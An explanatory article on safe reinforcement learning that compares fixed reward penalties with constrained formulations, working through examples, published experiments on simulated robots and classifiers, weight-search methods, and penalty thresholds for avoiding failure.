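# Fixed Penalties in Safe Reinforcement Learning and the Choice of Penalty Weight

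## What is a fixed penalty in reinforcement learning, and what is the alternative?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Safe reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which some ways of scoring well are unacceptable. For example, a delivery robot might save time by bumping into pedestrians. The simplest remedy is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a number before training starts, and the program loses that many points whenever something unsafe happens. The main alternative is to set a limit on unsafe events and search for the highest-scoring behaviour within it.

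### The basic terms

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. The agent is the learner, and the environment is the world it acts in. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, fully or in part, and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It can be deterministic or stochastic. A stochastic policy gives each action a probability and draws one at random. The policy is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters. An episode is one run of the task.

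The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole episode, and this total is the return. Most methods discount it:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further in the future they arrive. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, whereas the undiscounted sum would be infinite. Both the environment and the policy can be random, so the goal of training is to maximise the expected return J_r(π), which is the average return over all the episodes a policy π could produce.

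Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal alongside the reward. This signal, the cost c, either counts unsafe events (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise) or measures an unsafe quantity such as the strain on a motor. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the discounted sums of rewards and costs differ only in which signal is summed. The expected total cost of a policy π is J_c(π).

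### Subtracting cost from reward

A fixed-penalty method merges the two signals into one. In place of r, the agent trains on

r − λc

where λ, the penalty weight, is a constant of the designer's choosing. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, call this the penalised reward and show that its value splits cleanly: the expected return on the merged signal equals J_r(π) − λJ_c(π). Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a condition to the split, which is that reward and cost share the same discount factor. When they do, training on r − λc amounts to a search for the policy with the largest J_r − λJ_c.

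Suppose a robot has two routes to its destination. The safe route has a return of 8 and no risk. The shortcut has an average return of 10, but on 10% of trips the robot hits something, and each collision has a cost of 1. Ignoring discounting, under the penalised reward with weight λ, the safe route is worth 8 and the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.1λ. At λ = 10 the shortcut is worth 9, so the robot should take it, but at λ = 30 it is worth 7, so the robot should take the safe route. The better choice changes at λ = 20, where both routes are worth 8.

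The threshold is the extra return from the shortcut (2) divided by the extra expected collisions (0.1), so it is measured in points of return per collision and depends on how the designer scaled the points. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the routes are worth 80 and 100, and the threshold for λ rises from 20 to 200. With a weight of 30, the robot would then switch from the safe route to the shortcut, even though the task and the danger have not changed. Tessler and colleagues list this as a defect of hand-chosen penalties, which in their terms are not "reward agnostic".

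### The forms a penalty takes

Designers apply the penalty in several ways, and the same number can be harsh in one and trivial in another.

Many penalties apply at every unsafe step. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, the cost at each step is the amount of torque the agent applies, because the aim is to prolong the life of the motors. The total penalty grows with how long each incident lasts as well as with the number of incidents. Suppose a collision on the shortcut leaves the robot scraping along a wall for five steps, each with a cost of 1. The expected cost of the shortcut then rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the robot switches to the safe route at λ = 4 instead of 20.

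Other designers apply the penalty once, at the moment of failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies this version, in which the reward drops by a constant p when the system reaches a failure state, such as a fall. The system then moves straight into a sink state, which it can never leave, so the penalty does not recur. The penalty is discounted like any reward, so the penalty for a failure at step t lowers the return from the start by only pγᵗ. Massiani and colleagues note that their analysis extends to systems that continue after a failure, but p must then be larger because the agent can offset part of the penalty with the reward it collects afterwards.

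Ending the episode prevents that recovery, and it is often combined with a penalty. In a grid-world task that Tessler and colleagues modelled on a Mars rover, hitting a rock ends the episode and incurs a penalty of λ. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gets the same effect by making an unsafe state lead only back to itself, with a reward of −C on every step from then on. This is equivalent to a single reward of −C/(1 − γ). With the paper's γ of 0.99, a C of 1 is equivalent to a single penalty of 100. For the two-route robot, a C of 0.2 would match the threshold of λ = 20, if the discounting before the collision is small enough to ignore.

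Ending an episode can deter an agent even without an explicit penalty, since the agent loses all the reward it would have gone on to earn. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) relies on this and ends the episode whenever the agent violates a constraint. How well this works depends on the sign of the ordinary rewards, as *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) explains. If rewards are positive, a penalty of zero is enough, because zero is the worst the agent could get. If they are negative and the penalty is too low, the agent may break the limits to end the episode. For example, an agent that loses 1 point on every step, with γ = 0.99, faces a return of −100 if the episode never ends, so it does better by breaking a limit immediately and taking a penalty of 50. Thomas and colleagues were instead concerned about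 rewards that discourage termination. The standard versions of several walking tasks give a constant "alive bonus" on each step until the robot falls, and the researchers removed it from their experiments because it adds a safety objective to the task reward.

A recent variant makes termination depend on the size of the violation. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm, and they cut off its future reward with a probability δ that rises with the size of the violation, up to a maximum. This multiplies reward by (1 − δ) instead of subtracting a penalty from it, as r − λc does. The multiplication shrinks negative terms as well as positive ones, so any ordinary penalty still in the reward gets weaker when a violation occurs. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues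 avoid this by rewriting every such term as a non-negative reward. Their method needs no additive penalty weight, but they still set the maximum probability by hand in advance, and if it is below 1, the best policy will generally include some violations in exchange for reward.

### Stating a limit instead

The alternative keeps cost out of the reward altogether. Its formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the "de-facto standard" in the field. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning task: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, and for each of them a cost limit d that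 a person chooses. With a single cost, the problem is:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

A policy that meets the limit is feasible, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

For the two-route robot, the designer would instead set a limit on the collision rate. If the robot must commit to one route, a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip rules out the shortcut. A limit of 0.15 allows it, so the robot takes it for the extra return. Multiplying the rewards by ten doesn't change the robot's choice under either limit. The designer sets the limit in collisions per trip, a unit that has meaning outside the training code, and doesn't have to decide how many points a collision is worth.

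The limit applies to an average, so a policy can occasionally have an episode with very high cost if enough low-cost ones offset it. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven common ways to write a safety constraint, and some are much stricter. One bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and another requires the cost to stay within its limit at every step with probability 1. They count the expected total cost among the most popular formulations and attribute its popularity to how closely it resembles the ordinary return. This resemblance allows J_r − λJ_c to represent a single merged signal, and it also connects the CMDP to the fixed penalty.

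### A fixed penalty is a Lagrangian with λ held constant

The connection runs through the Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. For a CMDP with one cost it is

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

where λ, in this role, is a Lagrange multiplier. Suppose that someone chooses λ after seeing the policy, and chooses it to make L as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ pushes L down without bound. If the cost is within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the most damaging choice is λ = 0, which leaves J_r(π) untouched. The policy that does best against this treatment is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return, which is the solution of the CMDP.

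With λ fixed, the Lagrangian expands to J_r(π) − λJ_c(π) + λd. The last term is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best, and Massiani and colleagues drop it for that reason. This leaves the fixed-penalty objective, J_r(π) − λJ_c(π).

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning generally, makes the same point in terms of the training procedure. Lagrangian training alternates between improving the model under the current multiplier and updating the multiplier, which rises when the constraint is violated and falls when there is slack. If the step size of the multiplier's update is zero, the multiplier stays at its initial value and acts as a fixed penalty weight. Methods with a step size above zero are adaptive.

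The limit d appeared only in the dropped term λd, so a fixed-penalty objective does not include how much cost the designer would accept. The two-route robot takes the shortcut with λ = 19 and the safe route with λ = 21, whether the designer would accept one collision in five trips or one in a thousand. The designer has to match the weight to the intended limit outside the training run, either from theory or by trying several weights and measuring the resulting cost.

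### Why designers use fixed penalties anyway

Fixed penalties are attractive mostly because they are convenient. One line of code subtracts `lam * cost` from the reward before the learning algorithm receives it, so any standard algorithm can be used unchanged. Ramirez and colleagues describe similar advantages in deep learning generally: fixed penalisation yields a single objective that existing training pipelines can handle, it assumes little about the problem beyond differentiability, and each training step takes about as much computation as it would without constraints. By contrast, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that the CMDP approach typically needs a separate critic, a learned estimate of future reward or cost, for each constraint.

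Many tasks not usually described as safe reinforcement learning also include penalties. Tessler and colleagues cite a standard benchmark in which a simulated humanoid learns to walk. Its reward combines forward speed with a bonus for staying upright, a penalty for energy use and another for the force of the feet on the floor, each with its own coefficient. Adding a term for collisions is a natural step. Researchers also still use fixed penalties as a point of comparison. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists PPOCost among current methods, which applies PPO, a widely used training algorithm, to reward minus a fixed multiple of cost. Outside robotics, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) says penalties appeal in industrial process control for the same reason, that standard reinforcement learning can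 solve the penalised problem. It also warns that good coefficients can be hard to find and that penalties do not guarantee strict compliance.

The idea comes from penalty methods in classical optimisation, which replace one constrained problem with a series of unconstrained ones. The solver starts with a small penalty weight, finds the best answer, then raises the weight (tenfold, for instance) and solves again starting from that answer. As the weight grows, the answers approach the solution of the constrained problem. Fixed-penalty reinforcement learning solves only one problem, with a single weight, presumably in part because each solve would be a full training run.

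A classical penalty applies only to violations, and a fixed penalty usually drops this restriction too. In the form that *CSPO* (2026) gives for CMDPs, the classical penalty is a function of J_c − d that equals zero whenever the policy is within its limit, whereas r − λc penalizes any cost at all. Ramirez and colleagues exempt the classical methods from their criticism of fixed penalties for this reason. With a limit of 0.15 collisions per trip, the two-route robot would receive no classical penalty for taking the shortcut, however large the weight. Under r − λc with λ = 30, the robot takes the safe route and gives up 2 points of return to avoid a risk that the designer had already accepted.

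## What happens when the penalty weight is too small or too large, and why is the right one hard to find?

If the penalty weight is too small, unsafe behaviour still earns more total reward than safe behaviour, so the agent keeps doing it. If the weight is too large, the agent may stop attempting the task, because the surest way to avoid a penalty is often to do nothing. The range of weights that avoids both failures varies enormously from task to task. In one experiment, a fivefold increase in the weight changed agents from behaving unsafely to doing nothing. In others, a thousandfold increase made little difference.

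### Too small at 1, too large at 5

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) reports the well-known experiment on fixed penalty weights. The paper introduces CPO, an algorithm that calculates a new penalty weight at every update to keep expected cost near a limit. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents with fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50, using TRPO, a standard training algorithm with no safety constraint.

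In the Ant-Circle task, a simulated four-legged "ant" robot earns reward by running in a wide circle, but the safe region is narrower than the circle. The ant can physically leave the safe region, but it incurs a cost of 1 whenever it is outside. The researchers added to this cost the estimated probability that the ant would soon enter the unsafe region, so the penalty began before the ant crossed the boundary.

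Agents trained with a penalty weight of 1 maximised reward but incurred massive costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 minimised cost but never learned to earn any reward. On the same task, CPO kept cost close to the limit without sacrificing reward, which shows that a useful compromise existed.

The test included no weights between 1 and 5, so a weight of 2 or 3 might have worked. It also doesn't show why a weight of 5 failed. Earning nothing may be the best policy at that weight, or the agents may have settled for it before they learned to run. Another result in the paper makes the second explanation plausible. An adaptive baseline method roughly respected the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the cost spiked. During the first few hundred iterations, when the ant cannot yet run, it earns little reward to offset a penalty.

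### The same four weights on six robots

Tessler and colleagues ran a broader test a year later, using the torque cost from the previous section and limiting average torque to 25%. They trained six simulated robots with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, for a million steps each. They compared these with their adaptive method, RCPO, whose weight starts at zero and rises while torque exceeds the limit. Each cell below gives the final torque, then the return, and bold marks results within the limit.

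| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | Adaptive (RCPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% / 94.4 | 37.4% / 65.1 | 32.8% / 16.5 | **2.4% / 11.7** | **24% / 72.7** |
| Walker2d | **24.6% / 3364.1** | 28.4% / 3198.9 | **13.6% / 823.5** | **17.8% / 266.1** | 25.2% / 591.6 |
| Hopper | 31.5% / 2610.7 | 31.4% / 1768.2 | **15.7% / 865.9** | **14.3% / 329.4** | 26% / 1138.5 |
| Humanoid | 28.6% / 617.1 | 28.1% / 617.1 | 28.5% / 1151.8 | 30.5% / 119.4 | **24.3% / 606.1** |
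| HalfCheetah | 37.8% / 2989.5 | 40.8% / 2462.3 | **13.87% / −0.4** | **13.9% / −2.4** | 26.7% / 1547.1 |
| Ant | 36.7% / 1313.1 | 35.9% / 1233.5 | **16.6% / 1012.2** | **16.7% / 957.2** | **15.2% / 1031.5** |

On HalfCheetah, as in Ant-Circle, a penalty weight of λ = 0.00001 is too small to enforce the limit, and at λ = 0.1 the agent earns no return. The adaptive method keeps about half of the unpenalised return, with torque slightly over the limit. On Swimmer, the agent at λ = 0.1 loses more than four-fifths of its return and still exceeds the limit. Tessler and colleagues conclude that their adaptive method finds a feasible or nearly feasible policy on every robot. The policy stays within the limit on three of the six robots and exceeds it by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on the other three.

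The case against fixed weights is weaker for three of the robots. In Walker2d, the agent with no penalty met the torque limit and earned a return of 3364, against 592 for the adaptive method, RCPO, so the best weight in the table was zero. RCPO's weight rises above zero only if torque exceeds the limit, so torque must have exceeded it at some point in training, and the resulting penalty may have held back learning. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge Walker2d as an exception but do not explain it.

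In Ant, the agent trained with λ = 0.1 came within 2% of the adaptive method's return. Raising the weight a thousandfold, to 100, reduced the return by only another 5%. All three agents, including the adaptive one, used far less torque than the limit allowed.

Humanoid is the strangest case. No fixed weight brought torque under the limit, and at λ = 100 the robot used more torque than with no penalty. Moreover, λ = 0.1 nearly doubled the return while leaving torque unchanged. Neither could happen if training always found the best policy for its weight. Suppose π₁ is the best policy at weight λ₁, and π₂ is the best at a larger weight λ₂. Each must do at least as well as the other at its own weight:

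J_r(π₁) − λ₁J_c(π₁) ≥ J_r(π₂) − λ₁J_c(π₂)

J_r(π₂) − λ₂J_c(π₂) ≥ J_r(π₁) − λ₂J_c(π₁)

Adding the two lines cancels the returns and leaves

(λ₂ − λ₁)(J_c(π₁) − J_c(π₂)) ≥ 0

so the larger weight cannot lead to a higher cost. Putting that back into the first line shows that it cannot lead to a higher return either.

The Humanoid agents must therefore have been far from optimal, or the table must measure something other than what was penalised, or both. A million steps may be too few to train such a complicated robot. The table also reports average torque per step, whereas the penalty adds up over the episode. If an episode ends when the robot falls, a heavily penalised agent can reduce its total penalty by falling quickly, even if it uses a lot of torque per step. A return of 119 would be consistent with short episodes.

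The choice of weights also limits what the table can show. The second weight is ten thousand times smaller than the third, and for HalfCheetah any useful value must lie between them. The experiment shows that a careless guess can fail badly, but it does not compare the adaptive method with a carefully chosen fixed weight. Spoor and colleagues later made that comparison with 2,480 training runs.

### Why designers cannot simply calculate the weight

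Ramirez and colleagues list several reasons why penalty weights are hard to choose in deep learning generally, and the robot experiments illustrate most of them.

The weight depends on the units of both reward and cost. A designer who records torque as 25 instead of 0.25 must divide the weight by 100 to train the same agent, so no value is a neutral default. Two recent benchmark suites, *HASARD* (2025) and *CRAX* (2026), use a weight of 1.0 for their fixed-penalty baseline. *HASARD* describes this as equal weight between rewards and negative costs, and also as an arbitrary choice. "Arbitrary" is more accurate, because the two are weighted equally only if one unit of cost matters as much as one point of reward.

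The response to the weight is also nonlinear. Moving the weight from 19 to 21 switches the two-route robot of the previous section from the shortcut to the safe route, but moving it from 21 to 2,100 changes nothing. Ramirez and colleagues measured a smoother version of this with a simple classifier, which had to sort 400 points into two equal classes while giving the first class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights from 0 to 100, most of them about double the one before. Some of the results were:

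| Penalty weight | Average probability of the first class | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.75% |
| 0.46 | 51.1% | 99.75% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50% |

Below a weight of 1 the penalty has almost no effect, and above 4.6 it dominates almost completely. None of the 20 fixed weights produced the target of 70%. An adaptive method did reach the target, with an accuracy of 84%, and its weight settled at 1.83. Ramirez and colleagues note that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable fixed weight. Such a weight is hard to find because there is no way to know in advance that this is the interval to search.

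A weight that works on one task may not work on another. In the torque experiment, λ = 0.1 met the limit on four robots, but Ant kept 77% of its unpenalised return, Hopper 33%, Walker2d 24% and HalfCheetah none. Tessler and colleagues attribute such differences to the size of the returns, because a robot that earns more needs a larger weight before the penalty affects its behaviour. That fits their example of Ant and Swimmer, but not HalfCheetah, which earned more than twice as much as Ant without a penalty and lost all of its return at the same weight. The weight a robot needs depends on how much return it must give up for each unit of cost it avoids, and the total return is a poor guide to that.

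With several costs, the designer must choose the weights together. Suppose the two-route robot is also penalized for energy use, with a weight of μ per unit, and the safe route uses 3 units while the shortcut uses 1. The safe route is then worth 8 − 3μ and the shortcut 10 − 0.1λ − μ, so the robot takes the safe route only if λ is above 20 + 20μ. With μ = 1, the threshold for the collision weight doubles to 40. If the designer had settled on λ = 30 before adding this energy penalty, the robot would switch back to the shortcut. The search also grows quickly with the number of weights. Trying five values for one weight takes five training runs, but trying every combination of five values for three weights takes 125.

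#### Large weights and learning

Large weights also interfere with training itself, whereas the causes so far would arise even if training always found the best policy. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an agent facing a large penalty may at first attend only to the constraint and quickly settle into a poor solution. For example, before the two-route robot has learned to steer, it might reach its destination on one trip in ten, for an average return of about 1, and hit something on every trip. At λ = 30, setting off is then worth about −29. Staying put is worth 0, which makes it the better of the two behaviours the robot has tried, even though the safe route would be worth 8 once it could steer. If the robot stops moving, it never gathers the experience it needs to learn that route.

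A penalty weight that suits a trained robot can be too large for one that has just started training. A smaller weight early on would let the robot practise, but a constant weight cannot increase later.

Large weights also make learning noisier. According to *CSPO*, the large coefficients that penalty methods often require can amplify the variance of the gradient, the estimate of which way to adjust the policy, and lead to overly conservative behaviour. On the shortcut, a collision happens on 10% of trips, so the penalty per trip has a standard deviation of 9 points at λ = 30 and 90 points at λ = 300. At λ = 300, the algorithm would need about a hundred times as many trips as at λ = 30 to detect that one way of driving the shortcut earns a point more than another.

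#### No map from the requirement to the weight

Ray and colleagues describe the general problem as the lack of an "invertible map" from the desired safety specification to the correct trade-off parameter, at least one that a designer could check before training. Each weight leads, through training, to some level of cost, but the designer can find out that level only by training the agent. The designer also starts with an acceptable cost and needs to find the weight that leads to it.

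Even knowing the cost that results from every weight might not be enough to find one that gives the desired cost. For the two-route robot, every weight below 20 gives 0.1 collisions per trip and every weight above 20 gives none, so no weight makes 0.05 collisions per trip the robot's single best choice. Calculating the threshold of 20 also required knowing the return and collision rate of both routes, which in a real task are among the things that training is supposed to discover.

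When failure must never happen, designers can use mathematical results to find a large enough penalty, although its size depends on quantities such as the discount factor and the time it takes to fail. Ray and colleagues describe the more common situation, in which the designer has a limit on expected cost but no model of the task detailed enough to work out the trade-off.

### How designers search for a weight

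The simplest way to search is to train agents on a grid of weights. The useful range may lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, so the values usually grow by a constant factor. If cost falls steadily as the weight rises, bisection needs fewer runs. The designer starts with one weight that is too small and one that is too large, tries a value in the middle, and keeps whichever half contains the target.

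Ramirez and colleagues give a worked example from ordinary supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, that replicates an earlier experiment by Gallego-Posada and colleagues. A neural network learns to recognise handwritten digits and must keep no more than 50% of its connections active. The penalty is proportional to the share that is active. Ramirez and colleagues chose each new penalty weight by taking the square root of the product of the penalty weights at the two ends of the search range, which gives the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. They stopped once the share of active connections was within one percentage point of 50%.

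| Training run | Penalty weight | Active connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Each row is a complete training run. Ramirez and colleagues report a median time of about eight minutes for a penalised run, so the search takes nearly an hour. A constrained method can reach the target in a single run that takes less than 2% longer than a penalised one. The extra time matters little for a small network, but it is a serious waste for one that takes a week to train.

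The example is less persuasive as evidence that a wrong weight does harm. Ramirez and colleagues say that too large a penalty can reduce performance by removing capacity the network needs, but training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including the one that kept only a quarter of the connections. A designer who only needed to meet the limit could have stopped after the second run, since the other five were needed only to land close to it.

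Bisection would be less dependable in reinforcement learning because it relies on cost falling as the weight rises. In the torque experiment, torque fell with every increase in weight for only one robot, Hopper. For each of the others, it rose at least once, though for Ant by only a tenth of a percentage point. Bisection also needs a starting weight large enough to push torque below the limit, and none of the four weights in the table did that for Humanoid.

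Random variation between training runs increases the number of runs a search needs. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained ten controllers for a simulated quadrotor with the same low penalty and different random seeds. The typical share of safe episodes per seed was 45.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.2% to 89.7%. When results vary this much, a single run at each weight could easily mislead a search. Testing seven weights with five seeds each would take 35 training runs.

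In a simulator, these runs use only time and computing power. On a physical robot, the agent also collides with things in every trial where the weight is too small. Ray and colleagues add that finding the right weight does not solve this, because even a weight that produces a safe final policy sets no limit on accidents during training. They recommend judging methods partly by their average cost over all of training.

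### How wide the workable range is

Researchers published many more sweeps of penalty weights in 2025 and 2026, with results ranging from cases where only one value works to cases where the choice of weight makes almost no difference.

The narrowest range of workable coefficients appears in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the penalties are part of the learning method, not a safety measure. The sweep covered coefficients of 1, 2.5, 10 and 25 on three simulated tasks, with eight seeds each. Only 2.5 succeeded on all three, at rates of about 93%. At 10, the rates fell to 13%, 10% and 0%. Yet 2.5 worked for every group of tasks in the paper, so a narrow range can still carry over from one task to another.

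In *HASARD*, where agents learn to act from images, the response to the weight was more gradual. *HASARD* trained the fixed-penalty baseline with weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on the first level of every environment and found it "highly sensitive". The weights produced a wide range of trade-offs, with each reduction in cost requiring some loss of reward. This is easier to manage than the sudden collapse in Ant-Circle, because a designer who sets the weight slightly too high loses only a little. The weight of 1, though arbitrary, also did surprisingly well on some levels. It earned the highest reward of any method that met the safety threshold on one level of a task called Precipice Plunge, where it brought cost almost to zero, and on one level of another task, Armament Burden. A fixed weight can evidently compete with purpose-built algorithms, but the designer can't tell which weight will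 do so until after training.

Making the weight adaptive does not necessarily remove the sensitivity. *OSIL* (2026) presents a method for learning safe behaviour from recordings instead of by trial and error. The paper tests values from 0.0001 to 0.1 on one navigation task, both as a fixed penalty coefficient and as a setting of an adaptive version. Both versions were sensitive to the value, although the adaptive one consistently learned policies with lower cost.

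A badly chosen weight does less harm when something else guarantees safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with a safety filter that replaces any unsafe action with the closest safe one. Many unsafe actions lead to the same replacement, and therefore to the same reward, so the agent has trouble telling which of them was closer to being safe. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction supplies that information. The weight affects how well the agent learns, but the filter keeps the agent safe at any weight.

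Markgraf and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. On a quadrotor and a navigation task, the weights that worked well were largely consistent for each training algorithm. On a pendulum, larger weights in the reward could reduce performance significantly. Performance on the pendulum was much less sensitive to the weight when the researchers built the filter into the policy and applied the penalty directly in the policy update rather than through the reward.

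Sometimes a large penalty is a good choice. Yun and colleagues compared a low and a high fixed penalty on two tasks designed so that the path to follow leaves the safe area, with ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. In the first, a vehicle follows a curve that swings 2.5 metres to each side, while the lane allows only 1.8 metres. Raising the penalty increased the share of safe episodes from 1.8% to 100%, but the typical sideways tracking error also rose, from 0.53 to 1.11 metres.

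The second task has a quadrotor fly a vertical loop that rises half a metre above a ceiling. The high penalty raised the share of safe episodes from 47.3% to 99.9%, while the position error rose only from 1.00 to 1.14 metres. On both tasks the high-penalty agent was also safer than CPO and another adaptive method. The aim was to avoid every violation, so the designer did not have to hit a particular level of cost, and setting the penalty too high did harm only by worsening the tracking.

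A different form of penalty tolerates the widest range of weights. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) train agents to explore as evenly as possible while keeping within a limit. Their penalty is a weight β times the square of the excess over the limit, so it disappears once the agent complies, like the classical penalties in the previous section. On a small grid world, they varied β from 0.005 to 100. Violations shrank steadily as β rose, and once β was large enough for the agent to meet the limit, further increases hardly changed how well it explored. The weight mainly affected training time, which was about 2,200 epochs (rounds of updates) at the smallest weight and 10,000 at the largest. On a task with a cart and a swinging pole, weights from 10 to 200 also gave similar final results.

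## How large must a penalty be if failure must never happen?

If failure must never happen, and the agent can always avoid it, the penalty only has to exceed a finite threshold. Above that threshold, every optimal policy is safe, and raising the penalty further does not change which policies are optimal. This is the strongest case for fixed penalties, because the designer no longer has to find a weight within a narrow range. The threshold can still be very large, because it grows exponentially with the delay between the mistake that makes failure unavoidable and the failure. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, and training often doesn't reach one.

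### States from which failure can be avoided

A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a pedestrian ten metres away can no longer brake in time to avoid a collision. Thomas and colleagues use a similar example and call such a state irrecoverable. A rule against actions that lead directly to a collision would not help this driver, because the mistake came several seconds earlier.

Massiani and colleagues analyze the problem using the viability kernel, a concept from control theory. The kernel is the set of all states from which at least one policy avoids failure forever. Outside it, every policy eventually fails, so a safe policy never leaves it. The designer can usually list the failure states, such as collisions or falls. The edge of the kernel is much harder to find because it depends on the dynamics, which for the car include speed, distance and brakes. With a penalty on failure, the designer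 doesn't have to find this edge, because the agent can learn from the penalty which earlier states to avoid.

### Why a finite penalty is enough

The theorem concerns a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. As before, the agent receives a one-off penalty p, which serves as λ, when it reaches a failure state. Massiani and colleagues also assume that rewards are bounded and that an agent outside the kernel fails within T steps, whatever it does.

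Under these assumptions, an agent that leaves the kernel will incur the penalty within a known time. The discounted penalty is at least pγᵀ, and the agent can collect only a limited amount of reward before it fails. Raising p can therefore make the value of every state outside the kernel arbitrarily low. Inside the kernel, a safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return is the same for every p. Once p is large enough that any return after leaving is lower than every return from staying, no optimal policy leaves. The agent then maximizes return among safe policies, which is the constrained task the designer intended.

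In discrete time, any penalty above the following value is enough:

p* = [ R_U · (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min ] / γᵀ

R_U is the highest reward available outside the kernel, so the first term is the most an agent could collect on its way to failure. R_out is the highest reward for any action that does not lead into the kernel, and R_in is the lowest reward for any action that does. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe policy earns from any state in the kernel. Dividing by γᵀ compensates for the penalty's discounting.

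Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and T is 10. In the worst case, R_U and R_out are 1 while R_in and V_min are 0, and the formula gives a threshold of about 12.7. The formula generally gives an upper bound, so a smaller penalty may also work.

Penalties larger than p* do no harm in theory, because an optimal policy never incurs them. A designer who cannot calculate p* can in principle pick a number that is certainly larger.

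Whether a finite weight is enough depends on the shape of the penalty. *CSPO* points out that smooth penalties, such as the square of a violation, typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. Suppose a violation of size x earns 2x points and the penalty weight is β. With a squared penalty, the agent maximises 2x − βx², and the best violation is 1/β, which shrinks as β grows but never reaches zero. With a proportional penalty, the agent maximises 2x − βx, and the best violation is exactly zero for any β above 2. The penalty on failure is of the second kind, called an exact penalty.

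### How delay and discounting set the size

Thomas and colleagues derive a similar threshold with simpler ingredients. In their version the agent receives −C on every step after failure, and H is the longest possible delay between an action that makes failure unavoidable and the failure. An agent that takes such an action can earn at most r_max on each of the first H steps, followed by −C forever:

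[ r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min on every step, which adds up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if the delay is at most 10 steps, 1.7 if it is at most 100, and 151 if it is at most 500. The agent incurs C on every later step, so the equivalent single penalties are 100 times larger. The next table gives them for three discount factors.

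| Longest delay before failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 19 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 steps | 376,000 | 173 | 105 |
| 500 steps | 8 × 10²³ | 15,100 | 649 |

An agent with γ = 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything a hundred steps away, so a failure that far ahead can affect its current decision only if the penalty is enormous. Raising γ is often more practical than raising the penalty.

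A higher γ can also raise the threshold. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead, the agent can again stop losing points by failing. With a delay of 10 steps, the single penalty must then exceed 29 at γ = 0.9, 111 at γ = 0.99 and 1,010 at γ = 0.999. The threshold rises because an agent with a higher γ gives more weight to the future losses that failure would spare it.

Massiani and colleagues show both effects in one example that they solve exactly. A robot drives along a shelf and loses reward at a rate of 1 until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge instead, it earns reward at a rate of 1 while it falls, then breaks on the floor. The reward is deliberately perverse, so only the penalty keeps the robot on the shelf. With a shelf of length L, a speed of v and a fall lasting T, the smallest sufficient penalty is

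p* = τ(2 − e^(−L/(vτ)))e^(T/τ) − τ

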